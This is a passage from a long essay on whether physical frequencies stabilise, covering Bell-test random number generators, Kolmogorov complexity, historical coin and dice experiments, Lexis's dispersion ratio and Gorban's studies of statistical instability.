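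Vervoort argues that in a deterministic world the particles' hidden states and the measurement directions are linked, since the particles, the experimenters and their equipment all have causes in the Big Bang. He shows that if each pair of directions comes with its own hidden state, local causes can exceed the bound. But the same freedom would let us make the sum in Bell's inequality equal 4 as easily as 2.83, so the common origin does not explain why experiments agree with quantum mechanics. The correlations between hidden states and directions would also need to have the right form whether people, electronics or starlight chose the directions. Vervoort replies that what looks like a conspiracy to us might seem obvious to a greater intelligence. That may be true, but it gives us no reason to believe in the correlations. 't Hooft is trying to provide a reason with a deterministic model of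 the world as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules.

*Aspects of Superdeterminism Made Intuitive* (2022) goes further, arguing that probability theory is incompatible with this independence because changing the directions changes the experiment. We should indeed begin with a separate distribution of hidden states for each pair of directions, but probability theory allows these distributions to be equal, and Bell assumes they are.

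Physicists have tried to make a common cause less plausible by using light from distant objects to set the measurement directions. Scardigli mentions a 2017 experiment that used starlight and planned experiments with light from quasars billions of light-years away. Any common cause that arranged the results would have had to act before the light left its source. These experiments cannot exclude a cause at the Big Bang.

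In his 2013 thesis, Vervoort also suggests that a background medium could link the directions to the hidden states without any cosmic common cause. Alice's instrument would disturb the medium near her, which would affect her particle. He shows that neighbouring magnetic spins on a lattice can exceed Bell's bound in a similar way. But the lattice is static, so influences have time to spread across it. In the best experiments, Alice and Bob choose their directions too late for that. We can then let λ be the state of the medium just before they choose. Alice's result depends only on λ and her own choice, and Bob's only on λ and his. If the choices are independent of λ, the bound applies as before.

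### Certified unpredictability

Engineers now use Bell's theorem to produce random numbers. A series from a fixed formula can pass statistical tests, so passing them doesn't show that a series is unpredictable. A Bell experiment offers a better guarantee. If somebody knew in advance what every pair of particles would do for each choice of directions, and the results exceeded the bound, some of Alice's results would have to depend on Bob's choice, or some of his on hers. That person could use this dependence to send messages faster than light. So if such messages are impossible, and the directions are chosen independently, nobody can predict all the results.

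The guarantee can be made exact. Let X be the sum in Bell's inequality. If quantum mechanics is correct, the probability of guessing Alice's result for a given direction is at most

1/2 + ½√(2 − X²/4).

When X is 2, the best guess can be right every time. At 2.4 it is right at most 87 per cent of the time, and at 2.83 it is no better than a fair coin toss.

*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a generator of this kind at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each trial begins with a pair of photons with entangled polarisations and a wavelength of about 1,550 nanometres. While the photons are in flight, separate devices at two stations randomly choose between two settings, and fast optical switches apply them. Each station must record its result before light could carry information about the other's choice to it. The experimenters commit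 in advance to the parameters of the statistical test that certifies the results, then extract random numbers from those results. A public record of linked steps lets outsiders check that nobody has tampered with the procedure.

Another generator is much faster but has a weaker guarantee. *Device-independent, megabit-rate quantum random number generator with beam-splitter-free architecture* (2024) reports 1.8 million bits a second. A crystal emits pairs of photons around a ring, and each bit depends on which of two pairs of opposite points a photon pair comes from. The raw bits have a min-entropy above 97 per cent, so the best guess at a bit is right at most about 51 per cent of the time, and further processing removes most of the remaining bias. A third pair of points supplies photons for a continuous Bell test, which checks that the crystal is working properly but doesn't test the photons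 that produce the bits. The guarantee therefore depends on all three sources behaving alike.

Both generators need some randomness to begin with, since the settings in a Bell test have to be independent of the photons. A superdeterminist, who denies this independence, can therefore reject the guarantee. A proponent of Bohmian mechanics thinks the photons' behaviour was determined all along but can still accept the guarantee, because nobody could have known the hidden details. They expect the same frequencies as a believer in irreducible chance, for every choice of settings, and would be just as unable to guess the next bit. The two would have to settle their disagreement on other grounds, such as whether keeping determinism justifies accepting nonlocal influences.

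## Whether stability comes from how records are selected

Determinists and believers in irreducible chance both assume that stable frequencies are common in nature. Terrence Fine, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, questioned this in a 1970 paper and in *Theories of Probability* (Fine, 1973). He held that the apparent convergence of frequencies is "the outcome of our approach to data" (quoted in Vervoort) rather than a law of nature.

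The argument depends on a surprising link between disorder and stability. A long series of heads and tails with no pattern at all must contain about as many heads as tails. So if people use probability only for series in which they can find no pattern, they may have selected series with stable frequencies without meaning to.

### Strings that no short program can print

The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. This depends on the programming language, but Kolmogorov proved that some languages are optimal, meaning that no other language can shorten the program by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has very low complexity. So do the first million binary digits of π, an example from *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), because a short program can calculate them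 even though they look disorderly.

A program can always print a string by containing a copy of it, so the complexity of a string is never much greater than its length. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

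We can specify a string of 1,000 digits, 600 of them ones, by giving the number of ones and the string's place in a numbered list of all the strings of that length with that many ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the computer already has the string's length. The number of ones takes 10 bits. The list has about 2⁹⁶⁶ entries, so the place takes 966 bits. The total is 976 bits, plus a constant for the instructions that rebuild the string from these two numbers.

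A saving of 24 bits may be smaller than the constant. But with 60,000 ones in 100,000 digits, the same method saves about 2,900 bits, while the constant stays the same. A long string that no program can shorten therefore can't have 60 per cent ones.

The general result uses a quantity called entropy. For a frequency f it is

H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f),

which is 1 when f is one half and smaller for any other frequency. At most 2 to the power nH(f) strings of n digits have a frequency f of ones. If a string's complexity is at least n − d, and c is the constant, then

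n − d ≤ nH(f) + log₂(n + 1) + c.

Since H(f) is at most 1 − (2/ln 2)(f − 1/2)², it follows that

|f − 1/2| ≤ √(0.35 × (log₂(n + 1) + c + d)/n).

For a million digits, with c and d adding up to 100 bits, the frequency must be within 0.0065 of one half. The law of large numbers makes this very probable for a fair coin, but every string of that complexity has such a frequency.

The running frequency has to settle too. If we could shorten the first 100,000 digits by 2,900 bits, we could append the other 900,000 digits unchanged and shorten the whole string by nearly as much. So in a string that no program can shorten, the frequency is close to one half after 100,000 digits and stays close until the end.

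Frequencies remain stable under small departures from maximal complexity. V'yugin (2014), in *On Stability Property of Probability Laws with Respect to Small Violations*, credits Claus-Peter Schnorr and Vladimir Vovk with showing that the frequency of ones in an endless binary series converges to one half if the first n digits fall short of full complexity by an amount that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. Martin-Löf randomness is much stricter, since it allows only a fixed shortfall.

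Complexity also affects the patterns within a string. In *Statistical Properties of Finite Sequences with High Kolmogorov Complexity*, Li and Vitanyi (1994) studied how evenly blocks such as 00, 01, 10 and 11 must occur, and how long a run of a single digit must appear. *Randomness* points out that no maximally complex string has exactly as many ones as zeros, because perfect balance is itself a pattern. Only about 0.08 per cent of strings of a million digits are that balanced, so a program that lists only those strings can specify one of them with about ten fewer bits.

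### Vervoort's reply

Vervoort objects that Fine's theorem applies only to series that a computer program can generate. He writes that a series from a short program is deterministic by definition, whereas the frequencies of real coin tosses stabilize even though no algorithm can predict the tosses.

For every finite record, there is a program that prints it, so the existence of a program doesn't make a record deterministic. A short program would be a reason to suspect determinism, but no short program can print a highly complex string. If someone tosses a fair coin 1,000 times, the probability that the record has a complexity of at least 990 bits is above 99.9 per cent.

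Vervoort treats the unpredictability of coin tosses and their stable frequencies as separate facts. For a fair coin the theorem connects them, because a record in which no program can find a pattern has to be nearly half heads. He writes that the complexity of strings has little or nothing to do with physical randomness, but in a footnote he makes an exception for strings from a real physical source, which are the only ones that matter here.

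### Why nature's records should be complex

A better objection is that the theorem is the law of large numbers in another form. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that the proof follows the classical argument for that law. Both proofs count the strings whose frequency is far from one half and show that they are a tiny share of all strings. The law of large numbers follows because a fair coin will probably not produce such strings, and the theorem follows because they have short descriptions. A real coin could still produce them. To conclude that its frequency will settle, we have to assume that its record will be complex, and that assumption needs a physical explanation, such as the mechanics of the toss.

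Fine's defenders can reply that this assumption is about people, who choose which records to call random. But people also call records random when a program can shorten them. Suppose we write 1 for each six that a fair die shows and 0 for anything else. The entropy H(1/6) is 0.65, so a program can shorten the record by about 35 per cent because of the surplus of 0s alone. The record is nowhere near maximally complex, yet everyone calls it random, and the frequency of 1s settles at 1/6. The theorem about one half doesn't apply to this record, or to the record of any biased coin.

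*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) describes an extension to other frequencies. A string of N digits with M ones has a complexity of at most about N × H(M/N). If a string's complexity is close to this limit, the digits picked by any simple rule have nearly the same frequency of ones as the rest. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 digits are ones, but the frequency is 0.7 in the first half and 0.5 in the second. Describing the halves separately takes about 300 bits fewer than the limit for the whole string. Picking the first half is a simple rule, so a string close to the limit can't change its frequency like this, and its running frequency has to be steady.

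This is a finite version of von Mises's two axioms, and it works for dice as well as coins. But the frequency M/N comes from the record, so the theorem doesn't explain why a die gives 1/6 rather than 1/4, or why the next 10,000 throws should agree with the last. Two laboratories could each have a record as complex as its frequency allows, even if ones make up 50 per cent of the first record and 60 per cent of the second. We could also require the combined record to be nearly as complex as its own frequency allows, but then we'd be assuming that the laboratories agree.

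A series can also be very disorderly and still have an unstable frequency. For example, someone could toss coins in blocks, each twice as long as the last, with a 0.6 chance of heads in the odd-numbered blocks and a 0.4 chance in the even-numbered ones. The overall frequency would keep swinging between about 0.47 and 0.53, but very probably no program could shorten the record by much more than 3 per cent. An experimenter who rejected only records with obvious patterns might well keep this one. Kolmogorov came to distinguish the mere absence of regularity from the kind of randomness that probability theory studies. He saw no general reason to believe that a random phenomenon has a definite probability, in a passage that Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson quote in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* (2023).

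### Stability that comes from the model

People can also introduce stability through their choice of mathematical model. In ordinary probability theory, if a process is stationary, as the coin and cards are, its averages converge as long as they stay within bounds. So a scientist who sees no sign that a process is changing, and has physical reasons to think its averages stay within bounds, has to assume that they converge, even if they don't appear to in the data.

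Kumar and Fine (1985), in *Stationary Lower Probabilities and Unstable Averages*, thought it would be surprising if accepting stationarity committed anyone to stability. They had in mind flicker noise, a slow fluctuation in electronic devices. They built models that give each event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. One of these models is stationary, but its frequency of 1s never settles, because the chance of a 1 can vary from trial to trial between two bounds and the running average of that chance keeps swinging from one bound to the other. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, had already found that unlinked repetitions of an experiment favour unstable frequencies in models of this kind.

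Fine rejected de Finetti's view that probability is only a matter of belief. Fine (2003), in a talk also called *Theories of Probability*, put "PROBABILITY DOES EXIST" on a slide and complained that researchers neglected objective probability. He thought a physical tendency could be real without producing a stable frequency, a possibility that von Mises and Vervoort rule out by definition.

### Mondays at the factory

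Experimenters also work hard to make frequencies stable. Tutubalin, in Tutubalin and Alimov's collection, calls the right to use probability theory "a prize" for this work. He asks whether an article from a certain factory has a probability of being defective. Some workers may be hungover on Mondays, so he would compare the articles made then with those from other days. He would also check articles made at the end of each quarter, when the factory rushes to meet its targets. If the frequency of defects differs noticeably between these periods, he considers it useless to talk about the probability of a defect.

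Suppose the factory makes 1,000 articles a day, five days a week, and 10 per cent are defective on Mondays but only 5 per cent on other days. The overall frequency settles at 6 per cent, so the record will pass Vervoort's test. But selecting only Monday's articles changes the frequency to 10 per cent, so the record fails von Mises's randomness axiom. A program could use the same selection rule to shorten a record of 250,000 articles by about 1,100 bits.

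Tutubalin thinks probability theory is often most useful when it fails in this way. If the quality fluctuates, there must be a cause, and the factory can find it and make fewer defective articles. If the defects are already homogeneous, improving the quality may require a fundamental change in technology. There is no general procedure for choosing which days to compare, so someone must first suspect that certain days, such as Mondays, are different.

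Tutubalin would not use probability theory at all where nobody can repeat the conditions. A country's labour productivity over several years is a single series that nobody can run again. A geologist who samples a deposit along one line can't assume that samples along another will have the same statistical properties. Excluding such cases is reasonable, but it means people who study probability mostly see series whose frequencies are stable.

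Vervoort's advice to look for a disturbing cause can also lead physicists to divide a record. In an example from Vervoort, measurements of a magnetic field give 0.5 tesla for a long time and then jump to 0.7. Physicists would treat the later readings as belonging to new conditions, so each part of the record is stable although the whole is not. Dividing the record is good practice if they find the cause, but anyone can make an unstable record look stable by cutting it in enough places.

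### How much selection explains

All this must make stable frequencies seem more common than they are. Nobody has listed everything that people could repeat and worked out the share of cases in which the frequencies settle. Fröhlich and colleagues open their paper with a remark by Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky that researchers ignored other kinds of statistical behaviour while they applied probability only in the natural sciences. The two thought that deliberate human activity often breaks the usual regularities. Engineers have since measured unstable frequencies in physical processes as well.

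But selecting past records can't make future ones stable. Suppose all frequencies wandered, and a researcher followed 1,000 of them and published the ten that had moved least. Those ten would look stable in print, but if they had been steady only by luck, they would wander as much as the others in later trials. People chose coins and dice for games long ago, yet their frequencies have kept settling in trials made since then.

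Tutubalin's prize also involves more than selection. A factory that finds and corrects what goes wrong on Mondays changes its products, not just its records. Similarly, the physicists who tuned the bath for their oil drops changed how the drops moved. Such adjustments explain why stable frequencies are so common in laboratories. But they succeed only because some conditions produce stable frequencies, which no rule for selecting records can explain.

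Some frequencies are stable without anyone selecting the records. Radium decays at the same rate in a laboratory as in an untouched rock, and physicists have not had to discard samples that decay at other rates.

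## What a finite series of trials can show

Physicists can count the decays of billions of radium atoms, but anyone who wants to know whether a coin has a stable frequency has to judge from far fewer trials. The usual method is to fix a procedure, repeat it many times and see whether the running frequency levels off. Levelling off is weaker evidence of a stable frequency than it looks, because it can happen while the chance of heads is still changing.

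### The long records

The French naturalist Count Buffon published one of the first such experiments in 1777. He tossed a coin until it landed heads, and did this 2,048 times. This took 4,040 tosses, according to Poisson in *Buffon's Experiment*, so the frequency of heads was 0.507.

The mathematician John Kerrich was visiting Copenhagen when Germany invaded Denmark in 1940. While interned, he tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. A lopsided object can also have a stable frequency. When Kerrich and a fellow internee, Eric Christensen, tossed a wooden disc partly coated with lead, the frequency of one face settled at about 70 per cent.

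W. F. R. Weldon threw twelve dice 26,306 times and counted the fives and sixes. *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (Pearson, 1900) gives the total as 106,602. Fair dice should have produced about 105,224.

The largest of these coin records comes from František Bartoš and colleagues' *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Forty-eight people flipped 44 kinds of coin 350,757 times and filmed the flips. They got 175,421 heads. The coins landed on the side that had started facing up 178,079 times, and the wobble of a tossed coin can explain this same-side bias.

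We can compare these records by dividing each deviation by the standard error, which is the typical size of a deviation in independent trials. For Weldon's 315,672 dice, the standard error is √(315,672 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 265 fives and sixes. His excess of 1,378 is therefore 5.2 standard errors.

| Record | Trials | Expected frequency | Observed frequency | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
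| Buffon, heads | 4,040 | 0.5 | 0.5069 | 0.9 |
| Kerrich, heads | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5067 | 1.3 |
| Weldon, fives and sixes | 315,672 | 0.3333 | 0.3377 | 5.2 |
| Bartoš and colleagues, heads | 350,757 | 0.5 | 0.5001 | 0.1 |
| Bartoš and colleagues, starting side | 350,757 | 0.5 | 0.5077 | 9.1 |

In independent trials, a difference of more than two standard errors occurs about one time in twenty, and one of more than five occurs less than once in a million. So Weldon's dice were not fair, and the starting side does have an advantage. Both biases are less than one percentage point, and neither would have been clear in a record as short as Kerrich's. Detecting a bias of δ in a coin at two standard errors takes about 1/δ² tosses, which is 10,000 for a bias of 0.01 and a million for a bias of 0.001.

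Buffon had already written, in his essays on moral arithmetic, which Hey and colleagues translated, that a perfect die would have painted numbers, because hollowed-out ones make some faces lighter than others. He imagined a rogue who throws three dice 1,000 times before a game and finds that the total exceeds ten in 600 throws instead of the expected 500. This excess is 6.3 standard errors, so the rogue has good reason to bet on totals above ten.

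Before Pearson's paper, writers often judged by eye whether data agreed with a theory. The astronomer George Airy offered a set of errors in observing the Pole Star as proof that such errors follow the bell curve. Pearson calculated that if they did, a fit as bad as Airy's would occur only once in 71 such sets. For 1,000 shots at a target, an example from another textbook, the probability was about 15 in ten million.

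### A coin whose chance drifts

Suppose a coin wears down so that its chance of heads rises steadily from 0.45 at the first toss to 0.55 at the 10,000th. It never has a fixed probability of heads. After n tosses, we should expect a running frequency of about

0.45 + 0.05 × n/10,000.

The relative frequency of heads is 0.475 after 5,000 tosses and 0.50 after 10,000. On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, the second half of the curve looks nearly flat. Worse, the curve ends at one half, so the total number of heads is what we'd expect from a fair coin.

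The running frequency averages over every toss so far, so one more outcome hardly changes it, as with Vervoort's vaporising die. It would look steady even if the coin were changing quite fast.

The drift is obvious if we compare separate parts of the record instead. The first 1,000 tosses should contain about 455 heads and the last 1,000 about 545. The difference in frequency is 0.09, or about four standard errors of 0.022 each. Comparing the first 5,000 tosses with the last 5,000 gives even stronger evidence in this case, since the difference of 0.05 is five standard errors.

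Bartoš and colleagues divided the flips in their big coin experiment into blocks of 1,000 and found that the starting side's advantage shrank as people went on. They estimate that the chance of a coin landing on its starting side began at about 51.5 per cent and had fallen almost to 50 per cent after 10,000 flips. They suspect that practice makes people's flips less wobbly, though they can't rule out tiredness or waning attention. The overall figure of 50.8 per cent is therefore an average over changing chances, and would probably have been higher if more people had each flipped fewer coins.

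### Lexis's ratio

In the 1870s the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis turned the comparison of blocks into a general test. The encyclopedia article *Lexis, Wilhelm* describes his work as partly a reaction to Adolphe Quetelet and others, who had declared, with little evidence, that social statistics were stable from year to year. Lexis asked how stable these statistics should be if each year's figures were like draws from the same urn.

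Suppose we divide a record into blocks of m trials and work out the frequency in each. Lexis's ratio compares the spread of these frequencies with what the square-root rule predicts for independent trials with a fixed probability p:

Q = (observed standard deviation of the block frequencies) / √(p(1 − p)/m),

where p is estimated from the whole record. A ratio near 1 is what an urn would give. A larger one suggests that the probability varies between blocks or that outcomes within a block tend to agree. A much smaller one means the record is too regular. Strict alternation of heads and tails, for example, gives 0 for blocks of even length.

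Kerrich's ten successive blocks of 1,000 tosses contained

502, 511, 497, 519, 504, 476, 507, 518, 504 and 529 heads.

The counts for the ten blocks have a standard deviation of 14.4. The expected standard deviation for independent tosses is 15.8, so Q, the ratio of the two, is 0.91. With ten blocks of independent tosses, Q falls between 0.55 and 1.45 about 95 per cent of the time. For the drifting coin, Q would be about 2.2.

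We can do the same calculation for groups of different sizes, using the published totals of Bartoš and colleagues, if we measure each group's deviation in its own standard errors. The ratio is 0.99 for the frequencies of heads when the flips are grouped by kind of coin, and 2.4 for the frequencies of landing on the starting side when they are grouped by person. One person's coins landed on the starting side in 60 per cent of 2,800 flips, another's in 49 per cent of 14,324. Without the four people with the highest frequencies, the ratio for people is still about 1.6. So the frequency of heads did not vary noticeably with the kind of coin, but the starting side's advantage clearly varied from person to person.

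Lexis's first success was with births. Sheynin (2019), in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population and moral statistics*, translates an account of this work by Bortkiewicz, a statistician who continued it. Lexis took the sex ratio at birth in 34 Prussian districts for each of 24 months, and found that nearly every district's figures varied about as much as draws from an urn should. Yearly births in the English counties and French départements gave similar results, as did the ratio of boys to girls among children who died before about age five.

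Most other series failed the test. At later ages, the ratio of male to female deaths often varied many times more than draws from an urn would. Lexis thought this was because men and women face different dangers, which change independently. Population statistics and moral statistics, such as suicide counts, usually varied too much as well, even though people had been impressed by how little such figures changed from year to year.

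Lexis also found that failure was more obvious in large groups than in small ones. To see why, suppose the probability itself varies between blocks with a standard deviation of s. This adds s² to the variance of the block frequencies, so that approximately

Q² = 1 + ms²/(p(1 − p)).

If p is about one half and s is 0.01, Q is 1.02 for blocks of 100 trials, 2.2 for blocks of 10,000 and 20 for blocks of a million. The underlying variation is the same each time, but random scatter hides it in small blocks. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence of a constant probability unless the blocks are large or there are very many of them. The monthly births of a single district could look like draws from one urn even though Laplace's millions of French births showed a change.

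The Russian statistician Alexander Chuprov at first followed Lexis but later rejected the ratio for this reason. Sheynin (2009), in *Studies in the History of Statistics and Probability*, quotes his complaint that it doesn't sufficiently remove the influence of the number of observations. Chuprov was right that Q is a poor measure of how much a probability varies. But Q is still useful for detecting whether the probability varies at all, and we can use the formula to estimate s separately.

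A ratio near 1 also does not prove that every trial had the same probability. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* warns against this inference, and says it is doubtful whether the rule that works for births in districts also works within individual families. If some couples were more likely than others to have boys, a district with a steady mixture of couples could still have a ratio very close to 1.

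### Sorting trials by what came before

Comparing blocks can also fail to reveal a connection between one outcome and the next, so a good test includes a few of von Mises's place selections. One is easy to apply to Buffon's record, because every run after the first begins just after a head. Heads came up on the first toss of 1,061 of the 2,048 runs, or 51.8 per cent. The other 1,992 tosses all followed a tail, and 987 of them, or 49.5 per cent, were heads. The difference is 1.4 standard errors, so there is no good evidence that the coin's last outcome affected its next.

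The big coin experiment fails the same check. To make recording easier, people began each flip within a sequence of 100 with the coin showing the side on which it had just landed, so landing on the starting side meant repeating the last outcome. Heads came up on 50.01 per cent of all flips, but on roughly 50.8 per cent of those that started heads up. With so many flips, that difference is far too large to be due to chance. Yet this dependence would increase the variance of the overall frequency of heads by only about 3 per cent, so neither that frequency nor its spread between coins would show it.

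Runs of the same outcome provide another check. Pearson examined 4,274 runs of red and black at the Monte Carlo roulette tables in July 1892, and compared their lengths with those expected from a fair wheel. He put the probability of a fit this bad at about 1.5 in 10²⁹. A fault of this kind can exist even when red and black come up equally often.

We can also group Kerrich's tosses into fives and count the heads in each group. Treibergs (2014), in *Kerrich Example*, compares 2,000 such groups with the numbers that a fair coin should give. For instance, 76 groups were all heads, against an expected 62.5. Overall, independent tosses of a fair coin would fit worse about 44 per cent of the time. (Treibergs describes the data as tosses of five coins, but the heads add up to 5,067, so this is presumably the same record.)

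Another check is to sort trials by known conditions, such as who tossed the coin or the day a factory made an article. In an earlier experiment, Janet Larwood tossed a coin 20,000 times, always starting with heads up, and Priscilla Ku tossed one 20,000 times, always starting with tails up. Larwood's coin landed on its starting side 10,231 times, an excess of 3.3 standard errors, and Ku's only 10,014 times, an excess of 0.2. Pooling their results would have hidden this difference.

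But nobody can check every selection, and too many checks cause false alarms. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a good record, a hundred checks will reject it about five times. A rule chosen after seeing the outcomes, like Kamke's list of heads, can make any mixed record fail. So, as with Cournot's principle, we should choose the checks in advance or keep them few and simple.

One experimenter threw 219 dice 20,000 times each, 4.38 million throws in all, and recorded whether each result was odd or even. Most of the results were close to theory, but the experiment suggested that deviations that theory predicts 5 per cent of the time may occur between 7 and 15 per cent of the time.

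### Programs that pass

A pseudo-random generator is a program that calculates numbers that look random from a starting number, called the seed. RANDU, which was common on IBM computers in the 1960s, multiplied the last number by 65,539 and kept the remainder after division by 2³¹:

xₖ₊₁ = 65,539 xₖ mod 2³¹.

The seed is an odd number. Dividing each result by 2³¹ gives a number between 0 and 1, and we can record heads if it is below one half and tails otherwise.

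The sequence is deterministic, but the frequency of heads will normally be close to one half, for much the same reason as the frequency of red on Poincaré's wheel. A change of only 0.000015 in one number moves the next through the whole range from 0 to 1, so the strips of values that lead to heads or tails are extremely narrow. Knowing only that the last outcome was heads therefore barely helps predict the next.

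RANDU nevertheless has a serious flaw. Since 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, its square leaves the same remainder as 6 × 65,539 − 9. Every number is therefore six times the one before it minus nine times the one before that, once we drop the whole-number part. If two successive numbers are about 0.2 and 0.7, the next must be about 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4, which leaves 0.4. Someone who knows two successive numbers to three decimal places can predict the next to within 0.01. This pattern doesn't show up in the frequencies of single numbers, but a test of three numbers at a time detects it.

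Engineers now run suites of tests on their generators. The suite from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has fifteen tests, including some that count the 1s in the whole series and in blocks, and some that check the lengths of runs. Even a perfect source of random digits would sometimes fail a test. If fifteen independent tests each had a 1 per cent chance of rejecting it, it would fail at least one about 14 per cent of the time.

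A good generator passes because each test looks for a particular kind of pattern, and the generator's designers chose a rule that avoids those patterns. But a short program can print the whole output, which is itself a very strong pattern. A test could look for this by running the program from every possible seed and comparing the results with the series, but a 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. Anyone who has the seed can predict every digit. Passing a suite is therefore evidence that a series has stable frequencies and lacks certain patterns, but not that it came from chance. This is why the quantum generators rely on a Bell experiment for their guarantee.

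### How far a pass reaches

Kerrich got 2,533 heads in his first 5,000 tosses and 2,534 in the next 5,000. This is strong evidence against a steady drift in the probability of heads from 0.45 to 0.55, which should have produced about 250 more heads in the second half. A drift from 0.49 to 0.51 should have produced only about 50 more, which is one standard error, so the record can't exclude it. It also can't establish that the coin was exactly fair. Kerrich's overall frequency of 0.5067 is closer to 0.51 than to 0.50.

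Passing the tests supports only the claim that any bias, drift or dependence of the kinds tested was probably too small to detect in that many trials. Pearson similarly observed that a curve that fits a large sample will also fit a small one, but a curve that fits a small sample may turn out to be only approximate when the sample is larger.

The meaning of a failed test depends on which hypothesis failed. Pearson calculated that fair dice would give a worse fit than Weldon's only 16 times in a million. When he replaced the fair value of 1/3 with the observed frequency of 0.3377, the figure rose to 12 per cent. So the dice were biased, but the record is compatible with a stable probability. The coin experiment shows a different kind of failure, because no single probability of landing on the starting side fits everyone who tossed the coins. Each person may still have a fairly stable frequency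 after enough practice, so a failure can be a reason to define the set-up more narrowly rather than to give up on probability.

No finite record can prove that a frequency has a limit, or even guarantee that it will stay stable for the next few years. The sex ratio at birth in Austria was steady enough from 1877 to 1894 for a statistician to calculate how much future figures should vary. But between 1895 and 1905, the ratio differed from its earlier value by an amount that would very rarely occur by chance.

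To use a past frequency as a forecast, we have to assume that the conditions will stay the same. Alimov and Kravtsov (1992), in *Is probability a 'normal' physical quantity?*, call this assumption the principle of reproducibility. They accept that we can measure a relative frequency much as we measure other physical quantities, but think doing so depends on more conventions and hypotheses, each of which needs its own check.

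Some of the best support for these hypotheses comes from outside the record of trials. In Tutubalin and Alimov's collection, Tutubalin writes that there is no rigorous general method for deciding whether an event has a probability, yet he has no doubt that probability theory applies to Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. His confidence comes more from the theory that molecules are constantly striking the particles than from tests of stability. For coins, he relies on the experience of countless gamblers. The mechanics of the toss can also be used to predict when the frequency will change, which the gamblers' experience could not.

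## Processes whose frequencies do not settle

Kolmogorov did not expect every unpredictable process to have stable frequencies. *On regularities of mass random phenomena* (Ivanenko and Labkovsky, 2012) quotes a remark from the 1980s in which he used "broad" randomness for the absence of any regularity that would allow prediction, and "stochastic" randomness for the kind that probability theory studies. Coin tosses are random in both senses, but an unpredictable process whose frequencies never settle is random only in the broad sense.

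Émile Borel had suggested describing such a process more simply, by saying that the probability itself is changing if the frequency still fluctuates after a very large number of trials. The human death rate, for example, has changed over the centuries with progress in medicine and hygiene. A believer in propensities can accept this description, but it is harder for a frequentist because, as Fröhlich and colleagues object, it is unclear what a probability that varies over time means. If the probability can change at every trial, there is no series of trials whose frequency it could be.

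### Gorban's measurements

Igor Gorban suspects that every physical process is unstable if we observe it for long enough. *A Study of the Statistical Stability of Fluctuations in Air Temperature and Precipitation* (Gorban, 2011) examines 43 years of daily weather records from the Moscow area. Gorban first corrected for the seasons by subtracting the usual value for the time of year and dividing by the usual spread.

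Let Yₙ be the average of the first n corrected readings. If the average settles, the running averages Y₁, …, Y_N should differ less and less among themselves as N grows, because more and more of them lie close to the limit. When all the readings have the same variance, Gorban's index of instability is

γ_N = (expected variance among Y₁, …, Y_N) / (variance of a single reading).

The process is stable if this goes to zero. As a benchmark, Gorban calculated the index for uncorrelated readings with a constant mean and variance:

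γ_N = (N + 1)C/(N(N − 1)) − 2/(N − 1), where C = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The benchmark is about 0.033 for 100 readings and 0.0008 for 10,000.

Precipitation was stable by this measure over the 43 years, but the daily minimum and maximum temperatures showed instability within a few weeks. Gorban concluded that ordinary probability models can describe Moscow's precipitation over decades, but not its temperature.

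The temperature result is hard to interpret because it is compared with uncorrelated readings, whereas a warm day makes a warm day tomorrow more likely. The coin and ten cards, where each outcome repeats the last with probability 0.9, show how much such correlation can matter. If they produced one outcome a day, the index would be more than one and a half times the benchmark within a month. It would be about five times the benchmark after 1,000 trials and six times after 10,000. Yet the frequency of heads settles at one half, and the index itself falls from about 0.027 after 1,000 trials to 0.005 after 10,000. A high and rising ratio to the benchmark is therefore not enough to show instability. We would need to see the index itself stop falling, and even then it could start falling again in a longer record.

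Gorban's institute also tested many other processes. Its project record, *Investigation of Violations of Statistical Stability of Physical Quantities and Processes* (2015), lists the voltage of a city's mains supply over three days, waves on the Black Sea over a year and a half, the Earth's magnetic field over 13 years, and X-rays from astronomical objects over 15 years. Each process was stable for only a limited time. The researchers proposed that the same is true of every physical quantity except perhaps constants such as the speed of light.

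The classification of precipitation also changed. *Experimental Investigation of the Statistical Stability of Meteorological Data* (Gorban, 2017) classed precipitation in the Moscow and Kyiv areas as unstable, though much less so than temperature. The institute's records for the two cities covered 150 years, so a longer record may explain the change. That would fit the more cautious summary in *Phenomenon of Statistical Stability* (Gorban, 2014) that real processes are generally unstable but the instability matters only over long periods.

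The project record goes much further, concluding that practice does not confirm the convergence of frequencies and that probability has no physical interpretation. The measurements it lists cannot support this, because they include no coins, dice or radioactive atoms, and those of the weather and the Black Sea were not repeated trials of the same experiment. Gorban's institute may have seen mostly unstable series, just as people who study probability may see mostly stable ones.

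### Whether the conditions changed

One objection to Gorban is that conditions changed during the measurements, so the readings were not repetitions of one experiment. He would agree that the conditions changed. *The Law of Large Numbers under Violations of Statistical Stability* (Gorban, 2011) attributes the instability to the world being an open system in which everything changes, including statistical characteristics. *Statistical instability of physical processes*, a paper on measures of instability, likewise finds that changes in a process's expected value play an essential part in its instability.

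Gorban and his critics therefore disagree less about the weather than about what the empirical law of large numbers means. Gorban's data count against the law if it means that long records of natural processes settle, but they may have no bearing on it if it means only that frequencies settle when people repeat an experiment under the same conditions.

Vervoort defends the second claim, which he considers as well confirmed as any hypothesis in natural science. He could accept much of what Gorban found, since he already allows that the frequency of rain in a city may be steady for only a few decades. But he also advises looking for causes before rejecting the law, which protects it from every counterexample unless there is evidence, other than the failure to settle, that conditions changed.

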